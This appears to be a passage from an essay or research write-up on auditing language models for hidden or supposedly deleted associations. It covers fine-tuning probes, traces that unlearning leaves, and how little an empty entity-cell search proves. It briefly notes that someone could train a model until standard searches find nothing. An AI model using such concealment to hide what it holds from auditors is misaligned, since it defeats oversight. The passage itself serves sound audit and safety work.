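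An auditor can also test for a hidden association by training the model further, without knowing where the association is stored. Suppose a developer claims to have deleted 100 people's birthdays from a model. The auditor trains the model on 80 of them and asks for the other 20. The 80 birthdays can't be used to work out the other 20, so a model that had lost them all should guess right about once in 365 tries. Even two correct answers out of 20 would be strong evidence that the information was still in the weights. If the model gets none right, the deletion may have worked, or the training may have been the wrong kind to bring the birthdays back.

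An auditor may also be able to tell that a developer has tried to delete something. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (Chen, Pal and colleagues, 2026) found that unlearning leaves detectable traces in a model's behaviour and internal activations. These traces are evidence of an attempt, whether or not it succeeded.

### What an empty search is worth

The more reliably a search finds associations that are present, the more an auditor can conclude from finding nothing. In Qwen2.5-7B, the search for entity cells found a cell that passed the suppression test for 131 of 200 famous entities, which gives a usable estimate of how often the search succeeds. We can assume that the search never raises a false alarm, and that the auditor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model knows a certain person.

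Imagine 400 such searches, 200 for people the model knows and 200 for people it doesn't. The search finds 131 of the known people and misses 69. It also comes up empty for all 200 unknown people. So of the 269 empty searches, 69 are for people the model knows, which is about 26%. In general, if the initial probability is $p$ and the search finds a share $s$ of what is there, the probability after an empty search is

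$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)}$$

The auditor's probability that the model knows the person has fallen from 50% to 26%, which is far from showing that it doesn't. In Llama-3.1-8B, where only 40 of the 200 cells passed, a search that found nothing would lower the probability only to 44%. To lower it from 50% to 1%, the search method would have to be able to find about 99% of the associations a model stores.

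The true figure is probably worse for the people an auditor is likely to care about. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* deliberately used 200 popular entities, and it warns that ranking single neurons may miss knowledge spread over several. A rare name is less likely to have a cell. If the search finds only 5% of rare names, an empty result lowers the probability from 50% to 49%. The suppression test also requires correct answers about the entity, so an auditor who doesn't know the hidden facts can't run it. Someone trying to hide an association could also train the model until the usual searches found nothing.

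Running several searches helps only if they miss different associations. If two independent searches each detect 65.5% of the associations present, and both find nothing, the probability that the model holds the association falls from 50% to about 11%. But if both rely on the model having a neuron or feature for the name, they may miss the same rarely mentioned people, and the second search would add little.

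An auditor can estimate an audit's detection rate by planting similar associations in copies of the model and counting how many the search finds. The planted associations need to resemble the suspected one in how often it appeared in training and how the question is worded. Even then, the estimate will be too high if someone hid the real association more carefully than the auditor hid the planted ones.
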